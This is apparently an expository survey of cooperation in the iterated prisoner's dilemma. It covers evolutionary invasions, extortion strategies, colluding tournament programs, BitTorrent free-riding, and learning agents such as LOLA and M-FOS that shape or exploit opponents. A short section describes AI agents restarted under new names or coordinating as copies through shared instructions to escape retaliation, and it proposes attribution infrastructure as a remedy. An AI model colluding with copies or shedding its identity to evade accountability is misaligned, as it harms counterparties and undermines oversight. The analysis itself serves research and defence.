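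These strategies differ in how large an invasion they can survive. Bendor and Swistak showed that no population can resist every invading group as large as itself. As w approaches 1, any strategy that is nice and always retaliates at once comes close to this limit. Unconditional defectors are much easier to displace. In 200-round matches with random pairing, tit-for-tat players can displace them once they make up more than 1/397 of the population. Defectors can spread among tit-for-tat players only when about half the population cooperates unconditionally.

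This supports much of Axelrod's claim that reciprocity is robust, but the encyclopedia notes two limits. The result covers only single invasions, and a series of small ones could gradually reduce the natives to less than half of the population. It also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. An arbitrarily small group that makes fewer errors can overcome a population of error-prone tit-for-tat players.

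Mistakes can help other strategies, because they occasionally produce every sequence of moves and so reveal differences between strategies that otherwise play identically. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition, because two tit-for-tat players would do better to let an accidental defection pass than to retaliate.

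*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* finds that exactly three strategies with a one-round memory are stable when errors are rare but unavoidable: always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. The stability of win-stay, lose-shift must depend on the payoffs, since the strategy is slightly exploitable when they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Indirect invasions

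García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study invasions that happen in two steps. A strategy that does as well as the existing one drifts into the population. If it becomes common enough, a third strategy can invade that could not have done so by itself. They call this an indirect invasion, and their first example goes from tit-for-tat through always-cooperate to always-defect.

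A population of unconditional defectors can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat also defects in every round against them, so it can spread by chance. Suppose a new player cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds, this player earns 597 points against suspicious tit-for-tat and 198 against a defector, while the existing players earn 200 against one another. The new player therefore does better than they do if suspicious tit-for-tat makes up more than 2/399 of the population, or about one player in 200.

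García and van Veelen report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has a path of this kind leading out of it, if the game is long enough and any strategy is allowed. More sophisticated players would therefore not stop the cycles. How often a population cooperates depends more on which new strategies appear and at what rate.

They checked this in simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with a continuation probability of 0.75 and a temptation payoff of 4. All players began as unconditional defectors. Each strategy was a machine that switched between internal states, each with its own move. Random changes could add or remove a state, or alter a move or a response, and there was no limit on the number of states. The average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as the populations moved between defection and cooperation.

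### From defection to generosity and back

Tit-for-tat is often only a temporary stage in these cycles. Nowak and Sigmund's earlier simulations (also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) covered strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, with some randomness. Most runs ended in near-total defection. If the initial mixture included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, defectors still took over at first, but the few remaining reciprocators began to recover once the defectors had eliminated the players they could exploit. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced these reciprocators and persisted even when Nowak and Sigmund added small numbers of other players.

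Generous tit-for-tat needs strict tit-for-tat to displace defectors first. In a very long match without mistakes, a generous strategy that forgives a defection with probability g must make up more than g/(2 − 3g) of a population of defectors before it outscores them. At g = 1/3, that is a third of the population. Strict tit-for-tat, with g = 0, can outscore defectors even when it makes up a very small share of the population. Once the defectors are gone, it loses points in cycles of retaliation that generous tit-for-tat can end.

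Populations usually return to defection by way of unconditional cooperation. In a model by Lorens Imhof and colleagues, tit-for-tat players have a small amount deducted from their payoffs because their strategy is more complicated. Always-cooperate therefore beats tit-for-tat, always-defect beats always-cooperate, and tit-for-tat displaces always-defect. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows that chance is enough to keep a population moving between strategies even without this deduction. Its simulated population of 20 players spent much of its time drifting between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, until defectors could invade.

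García and Traulsen also warn that models with only these three strategies overestimate cooperation. Two of the three are cooperative, so even random changes of strategy favor cooperation. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which most modelers would leave out, could become about as common as always-defect.

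The results also depend on whether players make mistakes. Bruce Linster, whose work the encyclopedia summarizes, simulated 26 simple strategies that always carried out their moves correctly. Only grim trigger generally grew to more than half of the population. It had done poorly in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where a single accidental defection could end cooperation between two grim trigger players.

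### Why extortion fails in large populations

Extortioners run short of opponents to exploit, as Harrington's program did, and they also have to play one another. The table pairs the extortioner described earlier, which claims three times its opponent's gain, with four other strategies. The scores are long-run averages without mistakes. Two extortioners playing each other earn 1 point a round each.

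| Other strategy | With a copy | With the extortioner | Extortioner's score | Result in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | Both survive, with 5/9 cooperators |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 1.45 | 2.36 | Extortioners die out |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 1 | Extortioners die out |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither has an advantage |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found the same four outcomes in the version of the game with costs and benefits. In the last row, extortion is useful because extortioners can drift into a population of defectors and, unlike defectors, reward cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift can then spread and displace both. Tit-for-tat can also help win-stay, lose-shift replace defectors in this way. Extortion was never the most common strategy in these simulations,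 but it helped cooperation to start.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) studies a related strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two players using it also earn only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore has the higher average score in any mixture of the two, and it drove the other strategy to extinction from every starting point tested.

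Adami and Hintze then gave players of their strategy a way to recognize each other, such as a visible tag, and had them cooperate when they met. The strategy could displace unconditional defectors once more than 20 percent of the population used it. Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to counter the recognition, for example by imitating the tag.

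Generous strategies, by contrast, lose matches but spread. ZDGTFT-2 loses to Extort-2 by 1.67 to 2.33 points a round, but two ZDGTFT-2 players earn 3 points each and two Extort-2 players earn only 1, so ZDGTFT-2 has the higher average in any large mixture of the two. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin found that generous zero-determinant strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can replace any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't cooperate. Under some conditions, the generous strategies also did better than win-stay, lose-shift.

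### Where extortion persists

In a very small population, finishing ahead of the opponent matters more than earning a lot. In a population of two, an extortioner never meets another extortioner, and in a long match it never averages less than its rival. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund calculated that win-stay, lose-shift overtakes an extortioner with factor χ once the population exceeds 1 + χ players, or four players when χ is 3. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, extortion lost its advantage in populations of more than about ten.

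Extortion can also last when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Extortionate hosts then never play each other, and the microbes that cooperate with them leave the most offspring. Once the microbes always cooperate, a host would do even better by always defecting, but cooperating would then no longer benefit the microbes.

The hosts can keep their advantage if they evolve more slowly than the microbes. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually settled on extortion and received more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

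## Opponents that cannot be punished

Tit-for-tat can influence an opponent only by defecting in the round after the opponent defects. This deters an opponent who expects to play that round, can still be identified then, and cares about losing points. The models so far mostly assume these conditions hold, but real opponents often fail to meet at least one of them.

### A known last round

When both players know which round is the last, the reason to defect in that round also applies, working backward, to every earlier round. In a 200-round match, a player who starts defecting one round earlier gains 2 points if the other player doesn't do the same, but each player loses 2 points if both do. Followed all the way back, this reasoning has both players defecting from round 1 and scoring 200 points each instead of 600.

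This reasoning is called backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constant defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of such a match, so players who reason this way should defect in every round, whatever has happened before. Even a player who has just seen 150 rounds of mutual cooperation must, implausibly, assume that the opponent will defect next.

A committed tit-for-tat player does not reason backward from the last round. If its opponent cooperated in round 198, it cooperates in round 199, whatever is likely to happen in round 200. An opponent who knows the length of the game therefore does best to defect only in the last round, and tit-for-tat loses 3 points. Cooperation unravels completely only when both players look ahead and each is certain that the other does too.

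David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little uncertainty is enough to prevent this. In one version of their model, a player thinks there is a small probability q that the opponent is committed to tit-for-tat. Assume the worst about the alternative, so that any other opponent defects in every round. Over n rounds, constant defection then earns n points, plus 4 if the opponent turns out to be playing tit-for-tat. Grim trigger earns 3n against tit-for-tat and n − 1 against the defector. Grim trigger has the higher expected score when

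q > 1/(2n − 3).

In a 20-round match, the player needs to think there is about a 3 percent chance of meeting tit-for-tat. In a 200-round match, one chance in 397 is enough.

A selfish opponent who understands this has a reason not to defect in every round. Defecting at once would earn 204 points, because the other player would then defect for the rest of the match. Imitating tit-for-tat would earn both players 3 points a round, so the selfish opponent does this until the match is nearly over. This makes cooperating safer for the first player too. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and on q, but not on the length of the match. In a long enough match, the players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

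The uncertainty must include some chance that the opponent rewards cooperation. A small chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator would not change the player's choice, since defecting is the best reply to that opponent too. But the player need not doubt that the opponent is selfish. According to the encyclopedia, it can be enough for the player to think that the opponent might believe the player has such doubts.

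Some philosophers have argued that backward induction applies even when nobody knows which round is the last, as long as everyone knows some upper limit. For example, a shopkeeper and a customer can't make more than a trillion transactions, so they could reason backward from there. The argument fails if the chance of another round stays the same, because the match then has no upper limit. If the chance falls over time, the players could work out when it becomes too low for retaliation to deter a defection, and reason backward from that round. According to the encyclopedia, this is unrealistic because both players would have to know all the future probabilities and know that the other had made the same calculation.

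Short matches also weaken retaliation when the ending is random. Glynatsi and Knight found that always-defect had the second-best median rank in their tournaments with random endings and no noise. Uncooperative strategies took over the top places once each round had about a 10 percent chance of being the last, which means a chance of another round of w = 0.9. Cooperation becomes a best reply to tit-for-tat at a much lower value, w = 2/3, but tit-for-tat was only one of 195 strategies in the collection. The chance of ending was also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so about half of these tournaments had an expected match length of less than two rounds.

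### A new name for every round

Tit-for-tat needs to recognize an opponent in order to retaliate. If it treats every unfamiliar name as a new opponent, it cooperates with that name in the first round. These are the scores over 200 rounds:

| Opponent's behavior | Opponent's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates under one name | 600 | 600 |
| Defects under one name | 204 | 199 |
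| Defects under a new name every round | 1,000 | 0 |

Changing names gains the defector 796 points. It also removes the guarantee that tit-for-tat falls at most 1 point below the security level, because tit-for-tat now gets the sucker's payoff in every round. A longer match doesn't help tit-for-tat. When w is 0.9, the defector expects 50 points by changing names, 30 by cooperating steadily and 14 by defecting under one name.

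A fee of at least 2 points for each new name would stop this, because a single defection gains 2 points. Without such a fee, the tit-for-tat player has to treat strangers worse. Suppose it cooperates with a new name with probability x in the first round, and cooperates in the second if the stranger cooperated in the first. An opponent could cooperate in the first round, defect in the second and then change names, for an average of (3x + 5)/2 points a round. To keep this average from exceeding that of steady cooperation, x must be at most one third. When x is one third, an opponent who defects under a new name every round averages 2.33 points.

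Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit of one third, because a new name works like forgiveness, except that the opponent decides when to use it. Under the rule, honest strangers lose 2 points on average in their first round and must not retaliate.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large community. Players meet at random and can see the full record attached to their opponent's current name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

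If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke this rule in the previous period. But when players can change names freely, a defector can escape punishment by returning under a new name, because others cooperate with newcomers. Players could instead agree to defect forever once anyone defects. That would deter selfish players, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole community.

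Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Let q now stand for the chance that newcomers have to pay in a given period. A newcomer then does worse than an established player by q(2 − α) points on average. A defector gains 1 point and has a 1 − α chance of still being there to pay the dues. In a large community without mistakes, the dues therefore deter defection when

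q ≥ 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

When players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and q must be about 58 percent. The community then loses α/(2 − α), or about 5 percent, of the value of full cooperation, which is roughly half a point per player over an entire stay. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. A defector with a new name looks exactly like an honest newcomer, so the community can't treat them differently.

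Online traders already had similar customs. When strangers exchanged cards for the game Magic, the person without an established reputation had to send theirs first.

Entry fees let a community trust newcomers, but they work poorly when players differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. With α = 0.1, a fee has to be about 111 units to stop the rich from defecting and paying again. A poor player would gain only 10 points from a whole stay, so they would not join.

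Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single, permanent pseudonym. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. People remain anonymous but can't escape their record within the community. They could still return under an uncertified pseudonym, but others would have good reason to defect against it.

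### The colluding programs of 2004

Some opponents keep one name throughout the match and still don't respond to punishment, because their own scores don't matter to the people who entered them. This happened in a 2004 competition that marked twenty years since Axelrod's book. The organizers allowed researchers to enter more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton entered four groups of 28. That makes 112 of the 223 programs, the number Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also give. (Glynatsi and Knight give 60 out of 233.)

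The programs could communicate only through their moves. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain that each one opened with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, whatever its opponent did. One sequence identified the group's leader and another identified its ordinary members. After the opening, the programs behaved as follows:

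| | Against the leader | Against a member | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Cooperates with its copy | Always defects | Cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| **Member** | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always defects |

Over 200 rounds, a team member gives its leader nearly 1,000 points and holds a tit-for-tat outsider to about 200. The outsider retaliates and holds the member to about 1 point a round, but this doesn't hurt the team, which only needs its leader to win. In the standard tournament, the best Southampton program scored 117,057 points, while grim trigger, the best program outside a team, scored 100,611.

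Slany and Kienreich had tried something similar from Graz, with a team that included more than 10,000 clones, but the organizers rejected most of the clones. Slany and Kienreich calculated that another 100 helpers would have raised their leader's score from 96,291 to 196,291 points, while each program outside the team would have gained only 20,000 points.

The Southampton team also won the version with noise, where a mistaken move could garble the opening sequence. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its programs used coding theory to recognize one another despite the mistakes. For a second competition in 2005, the team used a 15-move sequence that remained readable with up to three errors. Rogers and colleagues tested this code against 18 other programs, with one move in ten going wrong. These are average points per round:

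| Team size | Leader | Whole team | Best outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.28 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.35 | 2.22 |

In the last row, an ordinary tit-for-tat player averaged 2.10, although the leader also played tit-for-tat against outsiders. The helpers averaged about 2.29, more than any outsider. They gave up points to their leader but gained more by cooperating with one another, because they didn't retaliate after mistakes. Without noise, outsiders that reciprocate can also keep cooperating, and helpers generally do badly.

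This affects whether a tournament can eliminate such teams by removing programs with low scores. Other researchers had found this approach moderately effective without noise. In the noisy simulations by Rogers and colleagues, a team of five still won 94 percent of tournaments in which successful programs multiplied. When the program with the lowest cumulative score dropped out after each round of matches, the team won every time.

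The organizers of the 2005 competition limited teams to 20 programs and added a tournament with one entry per author. Tit-for-tat came 14th out of 50 in that tournament, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such limits are hard to enforce. The Graz team had already entered colluding programs under an invented name, apparently without the organizers noticing. Slany and Kienreich also suspected that two weak programs in the single-entry tournament were helping the winner, because both kept cooperating while it defected. But the same two programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, with which they had no arrangement, so the pattern was probably accidental. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can determine whether a set of programs is colluding.

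### BitTorrent

These problems arise in BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading the same file also upload pieces of it to one another, so the original source doesn't have to send everyone a full copy. Each person would prefer to download without uploading. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, says that BitTorrent uses tit-for-tat and claims that it is more robust than any other known cooperative technique.

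The University of Washington's *Bittyrant* lecture notes describe the upload rule. A client, the program each user runs, uploads to the peers that have been sending it data the fastest and divides its upload capacity equally among them. It stops uploading to, or "chokes", peers that send too slowly. Clients also upload to some peers that have not earned it, which lets newcomers with no pieces to offer yet get started and helps clients find faster partners.

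Free trials can be exploited in the same way as tit-for-tat's opening cooperation. Suppose each client reserves one of its five upload slots for peers chosen at random. A peer that never uploads but has as many connections as everyone else would download at about a fifth of the normal speed. With five times as many connections, it could download at about full speed, as long as few others did the same.

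In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues built BitThief, a client that never uploads real data. It could download entire files even without seeders, the users who have the whole file and upload it without needing anything in return. Simple tricks gave it high download rates.

BitTyrant uploads, but only as much as it needs to. Suppose a peer sends 25 kilobytes a second to each of the four clients that send it the most, and the fourth of them sends it 10. A client that sends 11 gets the same 25 as one that sends 50. A client that can upload 50 could therefore send 11 to each of four such peers and receive 100 in total. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues measured a median performance gain of 70 percent for a BitTyrant client with a 1-megabit connection in real file-sharing groups. They also found that average performance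 can fall if every client uploads only as much as it needs to.

BitTyrant gains because BitTorrent differs from tit-for-tat, under which a player who gives less gets less back. A BitTorrent client rewards a peer for outranking its rivals, so a peer loses nothing by giving less as long as it keeps its rank. *BitTorrent is an Auction* argues that the system is better understood as an auction in which peers bid for upload slots, and that this explains why both BitThief and BitTyrant succeed. BitTorrent is therefore poor evidence that strict tit-for-tat fails when clients already know each other. But any system that admits strangers must decide what to give them before they contribute anything, and BitThief exploits that decision.

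### Agents that can be copied or restarted

An AI agent can have all of these advantages over a tit-for-tat player. Its operator can shut it down after it defects and start an identical one under a new name. The operator may also know when a task will end, or run many copies and care only about their combined result. Copies could recognize one another through shared instructions, without using any moves as a code. A tit-for-tat agent that loses its records in a restart also can't retaliate against an earlier defection.

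A reputation is more useful if it belongs to someone who outlasts the individual agent and bears its losses. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems for attributing actions to particular agents, their users or other responsible parties. Linking an agent to its operator would let a tit-for-tat player respond to one agent's defection by defecting against the operator's next agent. Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms could provide this link without revealing the operator's identity, as long as each operator gets only one. Giving one to every agent would not work, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

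## Agents that learn while they play

Most of the players described so far follow a fixed rule. A learning agent changes its rule with experience, so it can discover that an opponent rewards cooperation, but an opponent can also influence what it learns. In an early example, FELD's cooperative opening led DOWNING to keep cooperating long after FELD had begun to exploit it. Most of the recent agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to choose those that bring more reward.

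### Why independent learners end up defecting

Researchers call an agent a naive learner if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. According to *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites were the first to show this, in 1996, for agents that use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. Foerster, Chen and colleagues found the same in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) for agents that use gradient ascent, a method that changes a strategy in small steps in whatever direction raises expected reward fastest.

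To see why, suppose both agents start out playing almost at random. An agent that cooperates once instead of defecting loses 1.5 points on average in that round. It can recover them only if the other player becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round, where the agent would score 3.5 points more against certain cooperation than against certain defection. Cooperating therefore raises its total score only if the other player is at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Untrained agents hardly respond to each other, so both learn to defect more. Each is then in effect playing against always-defect, so it has no reason to change.

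Naive learners also have no reason to retaliate as a deterrent, because they evaluate each change to their own strategy as if the opponent's would stay the same.

Learning agents can also avoid mutual defection. According to Duque and colleagues, Quentin Bertrand and others showed in 2023 that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn win-stay, lose-shift when they start with optimistic estimates of what their actions are worth. DOWNING's results similarly depended on its starting assumptions.

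### Tit-for-tat when no move is labeled "cooperate"

Tit-for-tat can copy its opponent only if each move is recognizably cooperation or defection. In most games, a single action, such as a step to the left, is neither. Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted the strategy to such games in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) and called their version approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

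Their agent first trains two policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation, by playing against copies of itself. For the cooperative policy, both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards. For the defecting policy, each receives only its own. During the actual game, the agent then does the following:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, it estimates how much more the partner can now expect to earn than if it had followed the cooperative policy. It does this by simulating many continuations from each of the two actions.
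3. It adds this gain to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the defecting policy for enough steps to cost the partner more than the partner gained.
5. It clears the total and goes back to the cooperative policy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's partner gains 2 points by defecting while the agent cooperates, and loses 2 points in each round of punishment. One round only cancels the gain, so the agent must punish for two rounds to make defection unprofitable. Tit-for-tat needs only one round because its partner has to accept the sucker's payoff to restore cooperation.

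After punishing a defection, approximate Markov tit-for-tat cooperates again, whatever its partner did during the punishment. If each punishment lasted two rounds, an unconditional defector would get 5 points in every third round and win a 200-round match by 468 points to 133. Tit-for-tat would score 199 against the same opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last to limit this loss.

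Even a partner who knows everything about the agent provably does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating, as long as lasting cooperation is worth sufficiently more than lasting defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition reduces to w > ½, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The proof assumes exact policies and estimates, and that all ways of cooperating divide the rewards identically, since otherwise the players must first agree on a division.

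Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's color. The table compares the agent with its two component policies and with a grim trigger agent, which defects permanently once its partner stops following the cooperative policy.

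| Strategy | Score with a copy | Score with a defector, relative to mutual defection | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it compared actions. It counted any route to a coin other than its own as defection, though several routes are often equally cooperative. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat compares what the partner stands to gain, so a harmless difference in actions adds nothing to the total on average. Results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which conceding a point loses a player more than scoring one gains.

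Lerer and Peysakhovich then paired the finished agent in Coins with a selfish learner that started from scratch. The learner came to cooperate with the agent, but it learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. They could not repeat this in Pong because their training method became unstable.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents that reciprocate while they are still learning. These agents led selfish learners to cooperate more in games with two and five players.

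### LOLA

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), instead changes what the agent tries to maximize, and reciprocity emerges as a result.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next step it expects a naive opponent to take. For small steps, this gives the update

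Δθ₁ = δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ sets the size of the agent's steps, and η sets the size of the opponent's. The first term in the brackets is the naive learner's update. The second combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's strategy with how far the agent can influence that change by changing its own strategy.

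A simple case shows how this produces tit-for-tat. Suppose both players cooperate at random half the time, and the agent can start making its moves depend on the opponent's last move. The table shows how fast the agent's average payoff changes as it raises each probability of cooperating, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a very long match with η = 0.1.

| Agent's probability of cooperating | Direct effect | Effect through the opponent's learning | Total |
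|---|---|---|---|
| After the opponent cooperated | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After the opponent defected | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive learner counts only the direct effect, so it lowers its probability of cooperating both after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects, and moves toward always-defect. A LOLA learner raises the first probability and lowers the second, which moves it toward tit-for-tat, but only if η, the learning rate it assumes for the opponent, is high enough. If η is below about 0.07, the LOLA learner also lowers both.

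Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S, weighting each round w = 0.96 times as much as the one before. In 50 training runs, LOLA pairs learned strategies consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and averaged −1.06 a round. Naive pairs did so 20.8 percent of the time, but they averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection. When the agents had to estimate their updates from sampled play, the LOLA pairs' tit-for-tat rate fell to 66 percent and their average payoff to −1.17.

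A second set of experiments paired different kinds of learner:

| Pairing | First learner's average | Second learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

When a LOLA learner plays a naive learner, the LOLA learner earns 0.72 more than the mutual-defection payoff of −2, and the naive learner earns 0.46 more. The naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner. An agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA learner. A second-order LOLA learner, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, gained nothing from that assumption.

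Foerster and colleagues considered only learners that improve by small steps, and they expected that an adversary searching more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA. The basic version of LOLA also needs to know the opponent's exact strategy. In their version of Coins, LOLA agents with this knowledge picked up coins of their own color about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for agents that had to infer the strategy from the opponent's behavior.

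LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, and several later methods tried to fix this. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and it tries to make the two agents' expectations consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), a variant called SOS combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces a version whose results, according to Duque and colleagues, do not depend on how the programmer represents the strategies.

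### How M-FOS exploits naive learners

A LOLA learner looks only one step ahead in its opponent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, a method that accounts for the opponent's whole learning process. It treats that process as a larger game, in which each move is a choice of strategy for the next stretch of play and the reward is the agent's score in that stretch. The agent learns by trial and error how its choices affect what the opponent learns, so it doesn't need access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

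Under the same payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner's average was below its security level of −2. A fixed extortion strategy can't keep a learner below that level for long.

M-FOS exploits a learning opponent by changing strategy while the opponent learns. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates consistently, then alternates between an extortion-like strategy and outright defection. The learner keeps adjusting to a strategy that M-FOS is about to abandon. The harshest possible extortion, which leaves the opponent with exactly −2, would earn an average of at most −0.5, and M-FOS gets almost that much.

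This trick depends on the opponent learning slowly. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* also tested M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and works out the best reply before playing. Against this opponent, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion, with a nearly linear relation between the two scores that favors M-FOS. M-FOS also earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against LOLA, which confirms that a more farsighted opponent can exploit LOLA.

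*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that these strategies surprised the researchers, who had not programmed tit-for-tat into LOLA or extortion into M-FOS. Each agent was trained only to increase its own reward. Two LOLA learners reached reciprocity because each could influence the other, but an agent shaping a naive learner has no reason to stop at an equal split.

Research on no-regret algorithms, which do nearly as well over time as some benchmark, examines whether learners can protect themselves against all such steering. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) examines how much a strategic player can guarantee itself against any no-regret learner, and whether some learning algorithms limit the player to that amount. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that complete protection is practical. An efficient learning algorithm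 that resisted manipulation in every game could also be used to approximate Nash equilibria quickly in two-player games, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for doing so exists.

### LAFF: adapting without rewarding bullies

In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) aimed for a more limited guarantee. They designed their algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), to do well against several classes of opponent while giving none of them a reason to exploit it.

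They use a game of chicken to show how these aims can conflict. Both players get 0.5 if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. The best reply to an opponent who always goes straight is to swerve. A learner that discovers this earns 0.25 a round instead of nothing, but it also makes always going straight a good strategy for the opponent. If the two took turns swerving, each would average 0.625 a round.

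DiGiovanni and Tewari measure performance by regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned at a benchmark rate. The benchmark depends on the opponent:

- **Fixed strategy with a limited memory:** what the best reply would earn.
- **Unpredictable adversary:** the security level.
- **Follower, who learns a best reply to LAFF:** LAFF's share of a fair split if the follower insists on one, or of the most favorable split LAFF can enforce if the follower accepts anything.

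A fair split here maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains above their security levels. LAFF can enforce a split if its punishment would take more points from the opponent than the opponent could gain by deviating. In our prisoner's dilemma, the fair split is 3 points each, and two rounds of punishment are enough to enforce it. The enforceable split that most favors LAFF approaches 4.33 points for LAFF and 1 for its opponent, the same as under the harshest extortion.

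LAFF starts with the most ambitious target and lowers it when its average falls clearly short. These are its stages, with the targets they would have in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Stage | What LAFF does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns a best reply | up to 4.33 |
| 2 | Demands the most favorable split and punishes refusal | up to 4.33 |
| 3 | Learns a best reply | 3 |
| 4 | Offers the fair split and punishes deviations | 3 |
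| 5 | Learns a best reply | 1 |
| 6 | Guarantees itself the security level | – |

Against an opponent who almost always cooperates, LAFF would learn to defect, earn close to 5 points a round and stay in stage 1, so it would eventually close tit-for-tat's largest gap. Against an opponent whose strategy is very close to tit-for-tat, it would fail to reach 4.33 and settle in stage 3, where it learns to cooperate.

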